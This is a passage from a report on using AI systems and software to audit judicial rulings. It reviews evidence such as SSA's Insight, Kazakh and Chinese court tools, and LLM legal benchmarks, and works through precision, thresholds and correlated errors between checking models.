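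The models were also close to chance at picking the party that had won in court. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9 percent and Gemini 1.5 46.4 percent. The low agreement was partly by design, since the summaries presented both sides as equally strong and the judges themselves had disagreed. But the models agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time. If a court used several models to check one another, their agreement could therefore be weak evidence that they were right.

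Changing the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines whether models can reliably answer new questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and urges caution about using them for legal interpretation. It also discusses earlier work in which researchers got contradictory answers by slightly changing the query. When Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to GPT-5, it still followed the law every time, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording, at least on a clear problem.

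### Writing and grading a judgment

In most of these experiments, the model chose between two outcomes. A legal audit often also has to check whether the judge cited the right provisions and reasoned soundly from them. A study of a Polish professional exam tested this ability directly, with poor results.

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, take a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment in a hypothetical case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, on these two parts of the 2025 exam. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings. The official examiners graded the models' work.

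GPT-4.1 got 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and Bielik 70 percent. Claude answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time and got 20 of them right. On the written judgment, where 50 points out of 100 were needed to pass, all three failed badly. OpenAI's own GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case:

| Author of the judgment | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
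|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners and GPT-4o differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every one 28. The examiners found provisions that did not exist, real provisions applied to the wrong issue, and reasoning that contradicted itself. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal. GPT-4o's feedback was mostly about surface features, and its scores differed little between the best judgment and the worst.

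This is the most worrying result in the section for anyone planning an AI auditor, because grading a judgment is much like auditing one. GPT-4o missed serious errors even though it was given the correct analysis. The judgments were fluent enough that even the examiners at first thought they looked valid. Human judges usually write fluently too, even when they make mistakes, so an auditor that rewards good style would miss many of their errors.

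The study covers only three judgments, all written by machines, in one specialized field of Polish law. Every model in it has since been superseded, and progress may have been large. GPT-4.1 also scored only 50 percent in the car accident experiment, where GPT-5 scored 100 percent. Newer models might therefore write better judgments and grade them more strictly, but the improvement may not carry over, because choosing between two states is much easier than writing or grading a full judgment.

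The same models did very well at narrower checks. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues tested whether the models could extract the facts that decide if an appeal meets the formal requirements, such as when the appellant filed it, how much they paid and whether the other side received a copy. GPT-4.1 averaged about 98 percent accuracy on 101 cases. But only about 4 percent of the appeals were late, so the test included very few examples of the failure a court would most want to catch.

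Part of this success came from dividing the work between a language model, which found the relevant dates, and an ordinary program, which then calculated the deadline under the civil code. The same division could help with the percentage-based fines in AR-BENCH. A language model would identify the sum involved and the limits in the statute, and a program would calculate the permitted range and flag any fine outside it. The model could still pick the wrong sum, but a reviewer could check that against the case file in a minute or two.

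## Error-checking systems already used in courts and tribunals

The US Social Security Administration's Insight software uses language processing to extract the findings from a disability decision. Many of its checks then use fixed rules to test whether those findings are consistent with each other. Insight has a much fuller public record than the systems in Kazakhstan and China, and that record includes an outside audit.

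### Insight and disability decisions

The agency has about 1,500 administrative law judges, who work for it rather than for the courts and hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. They ask up to five questions in a fixed order: whether the claimant is working, whether they have a severe and lasting impairment, whether it is as serious as those on an official list, whether they can still do their former work and, if not, whether they could do any other job. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health coverage, as Glaze, Ho and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2022). Results have depended heavily on the judge. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that some judges granted more than 90 percent of claims and others less than 10 percent.

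Kurt Glaze, an agency lawyer who had spent years deciding cases, was Insight's main developer. The software works in four steps:

1. It extracts the judge's findings from the text of the decision, such as what physical work the claimant can still do.
2. It retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's database, such as date of birth.
3. It runs more than 30 checks for breaches of agency policy and for contradictions within the decision.
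4. It shows the user a flag for each possible problem, with links to the relevant policy.

Insight's simplest flags mark a citation to a federal regulation that does not exist or to a rule for the wrong age group. Others require more interpretation. For example, a judge might find that a claimant can lift only light objects but conclude that the claimant could work in a warehouse. Insight compares the finding with the job's requirements in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalog of jobs. The government last updated the catalog in the late 1990s, so Insight may flag a conclusion that conflicts with the catalog but is correct for the job as it exists today.

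Insight does not search the medical evidence, so if a judge misreads a scan and decides that a serious back injury is mild, the software will not detect a contradiction.

At the hearing level, a decision writer drafts the ruling from a judge's instructions and runs Insight on the draft to flag possible errors, so the writer or judge can correct a mistake before the claimant receives the decision. At the Appeals Council, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, analysts run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued, then recommend whether to uphold, change or reverse the decision or send it back to the judge (a remand). Insight does not recommend a remedy, and its interface displays a reminder that a flag is only a starting point for the user's own analysis.

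When the agency's inspector general audited the software, the agency required its use only on "fully favorable" decisions, which give claimants everything they asked for, though it planned to require it on denials too, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). One argument for starting with awards is that claimants who win don't appeal, and the agency reviewed only 1.6 percent of favorable decisions before payment in 2014 and 2015, so few mistaken awards would otherwise come to light. But under this rule, a draft denial received an automated check only if the decision writer chose to run one.

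### How accurate Insight is

The agency's largest study covered about 50,000 appeals-level cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Insight users finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6 percent of users' cases because of quality problems, compared with 21.5 percent of non-users' cases.

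These differences are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the software, and the more careful ones may have been keener to try it. Some of the additional errors they recorded may also not have been real, since an analyst who trusts a false flag will record an error that isn't there. The lower return rate suggests that this did not happen often. A trial that assigned Insight to some analysts at random would have shown whether the software caused the differences, and the agency had enough cases to run one.

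A second study found that Insight's precision was above 86 percent, but it covered only two of the more than 30 flags. According to ACUS, the agency includes a flag only if it is over 80 percent accurate. If "accurate" means precision, up to one in five alerts could be false. Neither figure shows what share of errors Insight catches. One user told the inspector general that they had found several legal errors in a decision for which Insight had flagged none.

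The inspector general also surveyed staff. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 80 percent considered its flags accurate and 74 percent found them useful. Forty-nine commented that the flags were not material to their review. A flag can be accurate but immaterial when it identifies a slip that does not change the result, like the harmless errors that appeal courts leave alone.

Appeals staff were much more likely than hearing staff to say that Insight made them faster. Among appeals staff, 75 users said it made them faster and 15 said slower, while among hearing staff 7 said faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that most of the feedback arrived after the writer had finished the draft, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. That extra work may be worthwhile, but it weakens the case for using an auditor to reduce delay.

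By the time of the audit, the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight, partly because it hoped better drafts would lead to fewer remands. The inspector general could not determine whether hearing decisions had improved or remands had fallen, because the agency had not collected the data. The office responsible for disability policy had also not reviewed the flags. The agency accepted recommendations to fix both problems, but told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands.

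Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands as limited. That admission carries some weight because it comes from Glaze and from Gerald Ray, a former leader of the appeals office where Insight began. US senators Wyden and Crapo wrote to the agency to ask what metrics it used to judge the software's success. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), Insight was still in use at both levels that year.

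### Why Insight would be hard to copy

The Insight software depends on years of work that most courts have not done. The appeals office had mapped agency policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Judges and writers also use standard templates that put the finding on the first question before the finding on the second, so the software can rely on that order. An ordinary civil judgment has no standard layout, and a judge may deal with the decisive point anywhere in 40 pages.

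How well an automated checklist works also depends on the kind of mistake. The appeals office analyzed its data and found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges and staff had developed shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result but sometimes skipped a required step. A checklist suits this problem well, though it would be far less suitable for a court whose judges completed every step but disagreed about what a statute meant.

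Immigration and veterans' tribunals are the most natural places to try a system like Social Security's because they decide many similar cases. ACUS suggests both, along with Medicare appeals. The Social Security experience is much weaker evidence that such software would work in a general trial court.

The same appeals office also used its data to examine groups of rulings. It made color-coded charts of the reasons federal district courts gave for sending disability cases back, and its executives described the differences between courts at several judicial conferences. Most of the judges there had never seen detailed data about their own decisions. Insight adds to this information. According to the *INSIGHT* entry in the US government's data catalog, it turns the text of hearing decisions into structured data. An agency could use such data to improve training or to put pressure on particular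 judges.

### Kazakhstan's search for anomalies

Kazakhstan's Digital Judicial Analytics service has a much wider scope. It draws on more than 15 million final decisions that the courts have converted into machine-readable form. In *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, Mergaliyev, chairman of the country's Supreme Court, writes that the service compares decisions, identifies anomalies and predicts the outcomes of civil cases. A judge who receives a new claim can search for similar cases, see how higher courts ruled on them, and get a percentage score for how closely an earlier decision matches the text of the claim.

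Mergaliyev says the service went into full operation in December 2023, but the Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), a profile of AI in the country's criminal justice system, reports that judges have used it since 2022. An earlier trial version could explain the difference, though neither account mentions one.

Only judges and court staff can use the service. An anomaly might be an award far below the usual amount or two opposite rulings on the same standard contract, but neither account defines the term. Neither explains who must act when the service finds an anomaly, or how many anomalies have turned out to be errors. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the service works as an auditor or is mainly a search engine that judges consult before ruling.

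Another Kazakh tool, E-Soty AI, has a more clearly defined job, but it checks litigants' claims rather than judges' rulings. It looks for filing in the wrong court, missing documents and arithmetic mistakes. In the first nine months of 2025 it reportedly reviewed more than 500,000 claims and found errors in 15 percent. A clerk can confirm most of these errors quickly. A court could run the same arithmetic checks on its own judgments, where a wrong total does more harm.

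### The fall in prosecutors' appeals

Kazakhstan also has a sentencing aid, Assistance to Judges, which reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases and calculates how accurate and fair sentences are. In a profile, the Blavatnik School cites a report that its use led to a 20 percent fall in prosecutors' appeals against sentences between 2020 and 2024. But the School also says that public records do not yet show the courts adopting AI in criminal proceedings as they have in civil and administrative ones, so even the extent of the tool's use is uncertain.

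Fewer appeals by prosecutors would not show that sentences had improved. Prosecutors usually appeal sentences they think are too light, so judges can reduce these appeals by becoming harsher. Suppose prosecutors appeal 100 sentences a year, and the tool then leads judges to add a year of prison in the 20 cases where an appeal seems most likely. If this prevents 20 appeals, the total falls by 20 percent, even if all 20 original sentences were right.

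The tool could also reduce prosecutors' appeals without changing any sentences. If prosecutors expect the higher court to trust the software's figure, they have little reason to challenge a sentence that matches it, even if it is unsuitable. Appeals might also have fallen because there were fewer convictions, or because prosecutors' superiors told them to appeal less. The reported result covers only appeals by prosecutors. Figures for appeals by defendants would at least show whether defendants had become more satisfied with their sentences.

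### China's deviation warnings

China's courts have gone furthest in having judges routinely compare their cases with past ones. Since 2015 they have developed software that finds similar cases, analyzes how earlier courts decided them and generates draft judgments. Ferrari and colleagues explain that a judge can upload a complaint or hearing record and receive a suggested outcome or an expected sentence. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases. Part of the purpose is to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and narrow their discretion.

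Deviation warnings alert judges when a sentence falls outside the usual range for similar cases. For example, if courts usually give between 8 and 14 months for a certain kind of theft and a judge enters 30, the software issues an alert. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes such alerts as part of Chinese judges' work and argues that they discourage nuanced reasoning. According to Ferrari and colleagues, a judge who disagrees with an AI ruling must, in some settings, explain why in writing.

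Supervisors inside the court can follow the case too. *被敞视的法官* (2025), by the legal scholar Fan Chuanming, whose title describes judges under constant observation, describes how digital tools have changed supervision from checks before and after a case to continuous monitoring during it. Fan writes that this makes procedure more standardized but also creates a risk of uniformity for its own sake. A warning that a superior can see puts much more pressure on a judge than one that only the judge can see.

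The comparison is only as good as the past cases it uses. China's public database holds more than 160 million documents, but courts have not published all their decisions, and Ferrari and colleagues point out that studies of the system have paid too little attention to the missing ones. If courts tend to withhold unusual rulings, the published cases will look more uniform than the full set, and the software will flag too many rulings as departures.

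Using the same collection of cases for both drafting and checking also weakens the check. If a judge adopts a draft that the software generated from similar past judgments, comparing it with those judgments will probably reveal nothing wrong. The check therefore works best on judges who write their own decisions and is close to useless for those who rely most on the software.

### Announced and documented use in China

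The most specific official evidence of a working audit system comes from Shanghai. According to the high court's procurement notice for the second phase of its "digital court" (*上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*), the project has issued systematic warnings of flaws in cases since 2023 to help reviewers. The warnings came from small models, each for a narrow situation. In *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"), Jia (2024) describes models of this kind that continuously review quality and warn of risks across trials and the enforcement of judgments.

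This design resembles Insight's separate flags more than a single model that predicts every outcome. One model might look only for interest charges above a legal limit, for example, so a reviewer would know exactly what to check. The procurement notice also describes plans to extend the system from supervising cases to helping judges while they work on them. Those plans show what the court wanted to buy, but not whether the new functions work.

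National targets need the same caution. The Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, called for a largely complete system of judicial AI by 2025 and high-level assistance throughout the judicial process by 2030. These targets show what the court's leaders wanted, but local courts may have done more or less.

System 206 suggests that the gap can be large. The technology company iFlytek began building it in 2017 with Shanghai's courts, prosecutors and police, to standardize evidence and make criminal cases more consistent. Studies that Ferrari and colleagues cite found that its benefits were uneven and that officials used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases. An auditor would probably find the fewest errors in such cases.

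Officials also have political reasons to announce success. Ferrari and colleagues quote an article by Stern, Liebman, Roberts and Wang arguing that the courts' technology supports a national story of being "first in the world". Stern, Liebman and colleagues also warn in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for government by algorithm may accompany attacks on judicial authority. Official statements are sometimes cautious, though. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in March 2026 against the unchecked use of AI in the courtroom.

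Chinese prosecutors, who can seek retrials, could use the same kind of comparison from outside the court. A search of civil judgments might show, for instance, that one lender had won dozens of nearly identical cases against borrowers who never appeared in court, a pattern no single judge would have seen. A prosecutor would still have to investigate whether the debts were real before treating any of the judgments as wrong.

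### Searching closed cases

Published judgments also let researchers test an auditor without involving a court. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of AI assistance for judges, searched 460,486 records from the public database for unusually harsh or lenient sentences. It trained a neural network to predict sentences, then used its own measure to identify outliers. The three offenses most prone to outliers were dealing in obscene material for profit, harboring criminals, and misappropriating an employer's funds.

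The researchers then examined misappropriation more closely. As expected, confessing reduced the sentence and taking more money increased it. But the effect of using the money for business was abnormal, and they suggest this may be one source of the outliers. This finding is useful to a court that wants to issue clearer guidance, even if no individual sentence proves to be wrong.

However, the study provides little evidence that the flags are accurate. Legal experts analyzed only two of the flagged cases, which the researchers chose as representative examples. These can illustrate how the method works, but they can't show how often its flags are wrong.

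Finding wrongful convictions would take a different kind of tool, because common causes such as false testimony may leave no trace in the judgment. An innocence project, which investigates possible wrongful convictions, would need software to search police reports, trial transcripts and laboratory records, and to compare a witness's statements from different times. A contradiction would give an investigator a lead, but it would not prove that the prisoner was innocent.

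### Citation and quotation checkers

Checking citations is much easier, and free tools already exist. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs Citation Lookup, which takes a reader to the case a citation refers to. A version for software developers can check every citation in a document against more than 18 million in the project's database and flag any it can't find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) presents these tools as a way to check AI output, chiefly in lawyers' work, but a judge's clerk could run them on a draft opinion just as easily.

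A flag means only that the citation has no match in the database. The case may be imaginary, the clerk may have mistyped a page number, or the decision may be real but missing from the database. Someone can usually find out which within minutes. As Hicks explains, the tool also can't tell whether a real case supports the point it is cited for, and checking that still takes a careful reading.

Commercial services called citators have long tracked whether later courts overturned or weakened a decision. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. If a court ran a citator just before issuing a ruling, it could catch a cited precedent that a higher court had overturned while the judge was writing.

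Even together, these tools would miss some obvious errors, such as the invented quotations, misnamed parties and nonexistent declarations in the rulings that Judges Wingate and Neals withdrew. If the cited cases were real, a citation check would have found nothing wrong. A program would have to retrieve each cited opinion and search it for the quoted words, allowing for marked omissions and changes, to catch the invented quotations. It would also have to compare the ruling with the list of parties and the documents in the court file to catch the other mistakes.

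### Drafting assistants as checkers

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, is testing an AI assistant from the company Learned Hand. The assistant summarizes case materials, researches the law and helps draft rulings. The pilot covers civil cases, costs more than $300,000 and runs until early 2027, according to SUD.UA's *California Courts Are Testing an Artificial Intelligence System to Assist Judges* (2026).

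Learned Hand links its output to the original case materials, so a judge can catch the software's mistakes by checking its summaries against them. None of its reported functions examines a ruling the judge has already made, so the product is not currently an AI auditor. A judge could perhaps ask it to find weaknesses in a draft, but the report gives no evidence of how well it would do this.

The table compares the main systems. In several cases the public evidence does not settle what happens after a flag.

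| System | What it reads | What it flags | Who sees the result | What follows | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight (US) | Disability decisions and case data | Policy breaches and contradictions | Decision writers, judges, appeals staff | Staff decide whether to correct the draft or recommend action on appeal | Precision above 86% for two flags; sensitivity unknown |
| Digital Judicial Analytics (Kazakhstan) | Past decisions and new claims | Undefined "anomalies" | Judges and court staff | Unclear | No figures in the accounts by Mergaliyev or the Blavatnik School |
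| Assistance to Judges (Kazakhstan) | Criminal cases; exact inputs unclear | Suggests a sentence and rates its fairness | Judges | The judge chooses the sentence | Fewer prosecutors' appeals, which does not measure accuracy |
| Similar-case software and deviation warnings (China) | Case documents and past judgments | Departures from similar cases | Judges; supervisors can also monitor cases | Some judges must explain disagreement in writing | Little public evidence |
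| Shanghai digital court (China) | Court case data | Flaws in cases, by narrow category | Court reviewers | Quality review | Official descriptions only |
| Sentencing study (China) | 460,486 published records | Unusually harsh or lenient sentences | Researchers | None; not a court system | Experts analyzed two cases |
| Citation Lookup (US) | Legal citations | Citations with no match | Anyone who runs it | The user looks for the case | Easy to verify each flag; does not test whether the case supports the point |
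| Learned Hand (US) | Case materials and legal sources | No reported flags on judges' rulings | Judges and court staff | The judge reviews the draft or summary | None reported for checking rulings |

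## False alarms, missed errors and manipulation of the auditor

The public record on Insight shows that two of its flags are usually right, but not how many errors the software misses. A court considering an auditor needs to know both, and also needs some idea of how common errors are among its own rulings. If errors are rare there, most of the flags can be false alarms, even from an auditor whose flags are mostly right where errors are common.

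### How many flags are right

Precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, depends on three numbers:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The first product is the share of all rulings that are wrong and flagged, and the last is the share that are correct but flagged.

AR-BENCH, the test with errors planted in Chinese judgments, offers figures to put into the formula. For Qwen3-Max, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.03 percent and a "macro-recall" of 89.78 percent, which is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. If four-fifths of the judgments contained an error, then:

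- sensitivity + specificity = 2 × 89.78 = 179.56
- 0.8 × sensitivity + 0.2 × specificity = 92.03

The solution is a sensitivity of about 93.5 percent and a specificity of about 86 percent, assuming the judgments used for scoring had the same mix of wrong and correct ones as the full benchmark. The exact mix matters little, since the results would be 93.3 and 86.3 percent if 82 percent of the judgments contained an error. The examples below use 93 and 86 percent.

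Suppose a court uses an AI auditor to check 10,000 rulings, of which 500 (5 percent) are wrong. The auditor flags 465 of the wrong rulings and misses 35. It also flags 14 percent of the 9,500 correct rulings, which adds 1,330 false alarms. Only 465 of the 1,795 flags, or 26 percent, identify actual errors.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for a specificity of 99 percent. It assumes a reviewer spends two hours on each flag, an invented but plausible figure.

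| Base rate | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision | Errors missed | Review hours | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 93 | 1,386 | 6% | 7 | 2,958 | 31.8 |
| 5% | 86% | 465 | 1,330 | 26% | 35 | 3,590 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 86% | 1,860 | 1,120 | 62% | 140 | 5,960 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 99% | 465 | 95 | 83% | 35 | 1,120 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 99% | 1,860 | 80 | 96% | 140 | 3,880 | 2.1 |

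Estimates of judicial error run from about 1 percent to 20 percent or more, so the same auditor's flags could be correct 6 percent of the time or 62 percent of the time. Its precision in an immigration court is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a commercial court. Even 26 percent precision may be useful. Reading all 10,000 rulings would take 20,000 hours, or 40 hours for each error found, compared with 7.7 hours per error when reading only the rulings the auditor flags.

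When errors are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. If 5 percent of 10,000 rulings contain errors, perfect sensitivity would add only 35 true flags, while raising specificity from 86 to 99 percent would remove 1,235 false ones.

Two hours per flag may be too few if the auditor's explanation is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 expert-checked questions. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or did not exist. The models had no access to the internet or a legal database, and such access would probably have prevented many of these mistakes. But when a flag cites an article that does not exist, the reviewer has to find that out before considering whether the ruling is wrong for some other reason.

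The 93 percent sensitivity may also be an overestimate, because planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones. If the auditor caught only half of the real errors, it would find 250 and miss 250, and its precision at a 5 percent base rate would fall to 16 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that judge AI agents carrying out transactions, cites 2024 work by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude caught far fewer real errors in other models' answers than people did. Those models are old, but the gap is a reason to measure sensitivity on real errors.

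### Estimating a court's error rate from its flags

In the main example the auditor flags 18 percent of rulings, although only 5 percent are wrong. A newspaper that reported the flags as errors would more than triple the court's true error rate. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Catching One in Five* applies to model judges, corrects for this:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

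With the numbers above, this is (0.1795 + 0.86 − 1) ÷ (0.93 + 0.86 − 1), or 5 percent.

The correction works only if the court knows the auditor's specificity very accurately, because a small error in that figure can cause a large error in the estimate of how often judges make mistakes. If the true specificity were 84 percent, the same number of flags would imply an error rate of 2.5 percent. At 82 percent, the formula gives a result just below zero.

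### Choosing a threshold

An auditor can score each ruling, and the court then chooses how high a score triggers a flag. AR-BENCH allowed only a yes-or-no answer, so nobody could adjust the balance between false alarms and missed errors. A court would want to adjust it because one mistake usually does more harm than the other.

Let *N* be the cost of needlessly reviewing a correct ruling, *M* the cost of missing a wrong one, and *p* the chance that a particular ruling is wrong. Leaving the ruling unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*. The court should flag the ruling when the first is larger, which happens when:

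*p* > *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*)

If missing a small mistake in legal costs is as bad as three needless reviews, the threshold for review is a 25 percent chance of error. If missing a wrongful conviction is as bad as 500 needless reviews, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent.

In the main example, 35 of the 8,205 unflagged rulings are wrong, or about 0.4 percent. If those rulings were convictions, that error rate would be above the second threshold. A court that acted on its own valuation would then have to review every conviction, and could use the auditor only to decide which to read first.

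The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they notice only half, a review is worth half as much and the threshold roughly doubles.

The same reasoning can help a court choose between auditors. On AR-BENCH, Kimi-K2-Thinking had a sensitivity of about 98 percent and a specificity of 71 percent, while DeepSeek's thinking model had 87 and 91 percent. If 500 of 10,000 rulings contained errors, Kimi would find 55 more of them than DeepSeek but raise 1,900 more false alarms, or about 35 for each additional error found. DeepSeek is the better choice if a missed error is less harmful than 35 needless reviews. That is probably true in most small civil cases, but Kimi may be better for cases with long prison sentences.

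A single threshold can be unfair if scores are less reliable for some litigants. Appeals by people without lawyers may have artificially low scores because judges neglected similar appeals in the past. Copus suggests comparing these appeals only with one another and giving them a separate threshold, and likens this to affirmative action. Reviewers would see more false alarms in this group if most of the low scores were accurate, but they would also have a better chance of finding errors that past neglect concealed.

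### Testing an auditor without an answer key

All of these calculations need a sensitivity and a specificity. Measuring them seems to require a list of rulings known to be right or wrong, which no court has, but there are four partial substitutes.

The most obvious option is a panel of experienced judges who review a mix of flagged and unflagged rulings without knowing which are which, since a reviewer who sees a flag may simply accept it. Copus proposes similar committees to build better training data, in which lawyers and professors would study the briefs in current cases and donate their own recommendations.

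Experts may not agree enough to settle whether the auditor was right, however. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of legal arguments and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, little better than the 90 or so expected from coin flips. Judges looking for errors in rulings might agree more often, since they have more experience and whether a ruling contains an error is often a clearer question than which argument is more persuasive. But if a panel splits two to one on a ruling, its majority verdict is weak evidence about whether the auditor was right.

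A panel can also check for too few kinds of error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals checks a random sample of draft decisions each month for certain types of error that it has defined itself, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Board reported that 94 percent of its 2018 decisions were accurate, in a year when its output rose from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, written by researchers who had studied the Board, flatly rejects the idea that it had found a way to decide so many cases well. If reviewers count only the errors on an official list, an auditor that finds a different kind of error will appear to have raised a false alarm.

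Testers who plant errors in judgments don't need agreement on what counts as an error, because they know what they changed. But they can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the result depends on how thoroughly they alter the judgment. When Li and colleagues altered a judgment's result but left its sound reasoning in place, Qwen3-Max detected the errors with 97.1 percent accuracy. When they also altered the reasoning to match, which is closer to what a mistaken judge would write, accuracy was 94.6 percent.

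Tests with planted errors can also exaggerate false alarms, since the "correct" documents may contain mistakes that nobody planted. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes an experiment in which model judges checked answers against source documents. People examined 25 answers that a model judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted false claim. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error. Two were labeling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a definite false alarm. Court judgments probably contain fewer errors than those answers, but if half of Qwen3-Max's false alarms on AR-BENCH were real errors, its specificity would be about 93 percent instead of 86. Before using such a test to reject an auditor, a court should have someone read a sample of the apparent false alarms.

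Later reversals are a useful test of the auditor because real judges decide them in real cases. The court can run the auditor when a ruling comes out, seal the result, and compare it with the outcome of the appeal a year or two later. Sealing is essential because lawyers who learn that a ruling against them was flagged are more likely to appeal. Flagged rulings would then be appealed, and perhaps reversed, more often, which would make the auditor look better than it is. Even a sealed test covers only appealed rulings, and a higher court that defers to the lower court on facts may uphold a finding that the auditor was right to flag. The Veterans' Board tracks the results of further appeals alongside its own monthly checks, which is sensible because the two measures have different weaknesses.

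None of these methods reliably finds the errors that both the auditor and the parties missed. Someone has to read a random sample of unflagged rulings to find them. Copus recommends examining a few randomly chosen cases extensively, and drawing more of them from groups for which the model's accuracy is most in doubt, such as people without lawyers. These checks would also reveal technical failures, such as the program misreading the court's data after a change in format.

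Random review on a large scale is feasible. The Veterans' Board did it for nearly 15 years, as Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) describe in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. Full-time staff attorneys read a random 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so the judge could correct it before the decision went out.

Errors among unflagged rulings should be rare, so small samples show little. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 8,205 unflagged rulings in the main example and find no errors. Statistically, up to about 3 percent of the unflagged rulings could still be wrong. That would mean 246 missed errors and a sensitivity of only 65 percent. After 500 reviews that find no errors, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, or 49 missed errors, and the sensitivity must be at least about 90 percent. At two hours each, those 500 reviews would take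 1,000 hours, and the result would still depend on the reviewers having missed no errors themselves.

### Two auditors that make the same mistake

A cheaper safeguard would be to have a second model check the first. This helps only when the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept something false. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

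share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose two auditors each miss 10 percent of wrong rulings. If their errors were independent, only 1 percent of wrong rulings would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, about 3.3 percent would. With perfect correlation, the figure would be 10 percent, because the second auditor would catch no errors that the first had missed.

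The researchers tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims. For some pairs, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as where it came from.

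Models are trained on much of the same text, which may be one reason they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, but checking one good model with another may provide a less independent review than it seems to.

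Comparing two models' answers can sometimes reveal a shared mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite in separate questions. In a court, these might be "the appeal met the deadline" and "the appeal missed the deadline". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. Training a model to be consistent therefore removes contradictions but may leave mistakes of this second kind.

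Shared errors are a particular concern when judges use language models to draft rulings, because an auditor built on a similar model could miss the mistakes that the drafting model introduced. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on fixed claims and note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another wrote. Agreement between two models is therefore poor grounds for clearing a ruling, though disagreement is easy to check for and still a useful reason to look more closely.

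### How far good advocacy sways a model

The errors discussed so far are accidental. But litigants have a stake in what the auditor flags, and many employ lawyers, who are paid to persuade.

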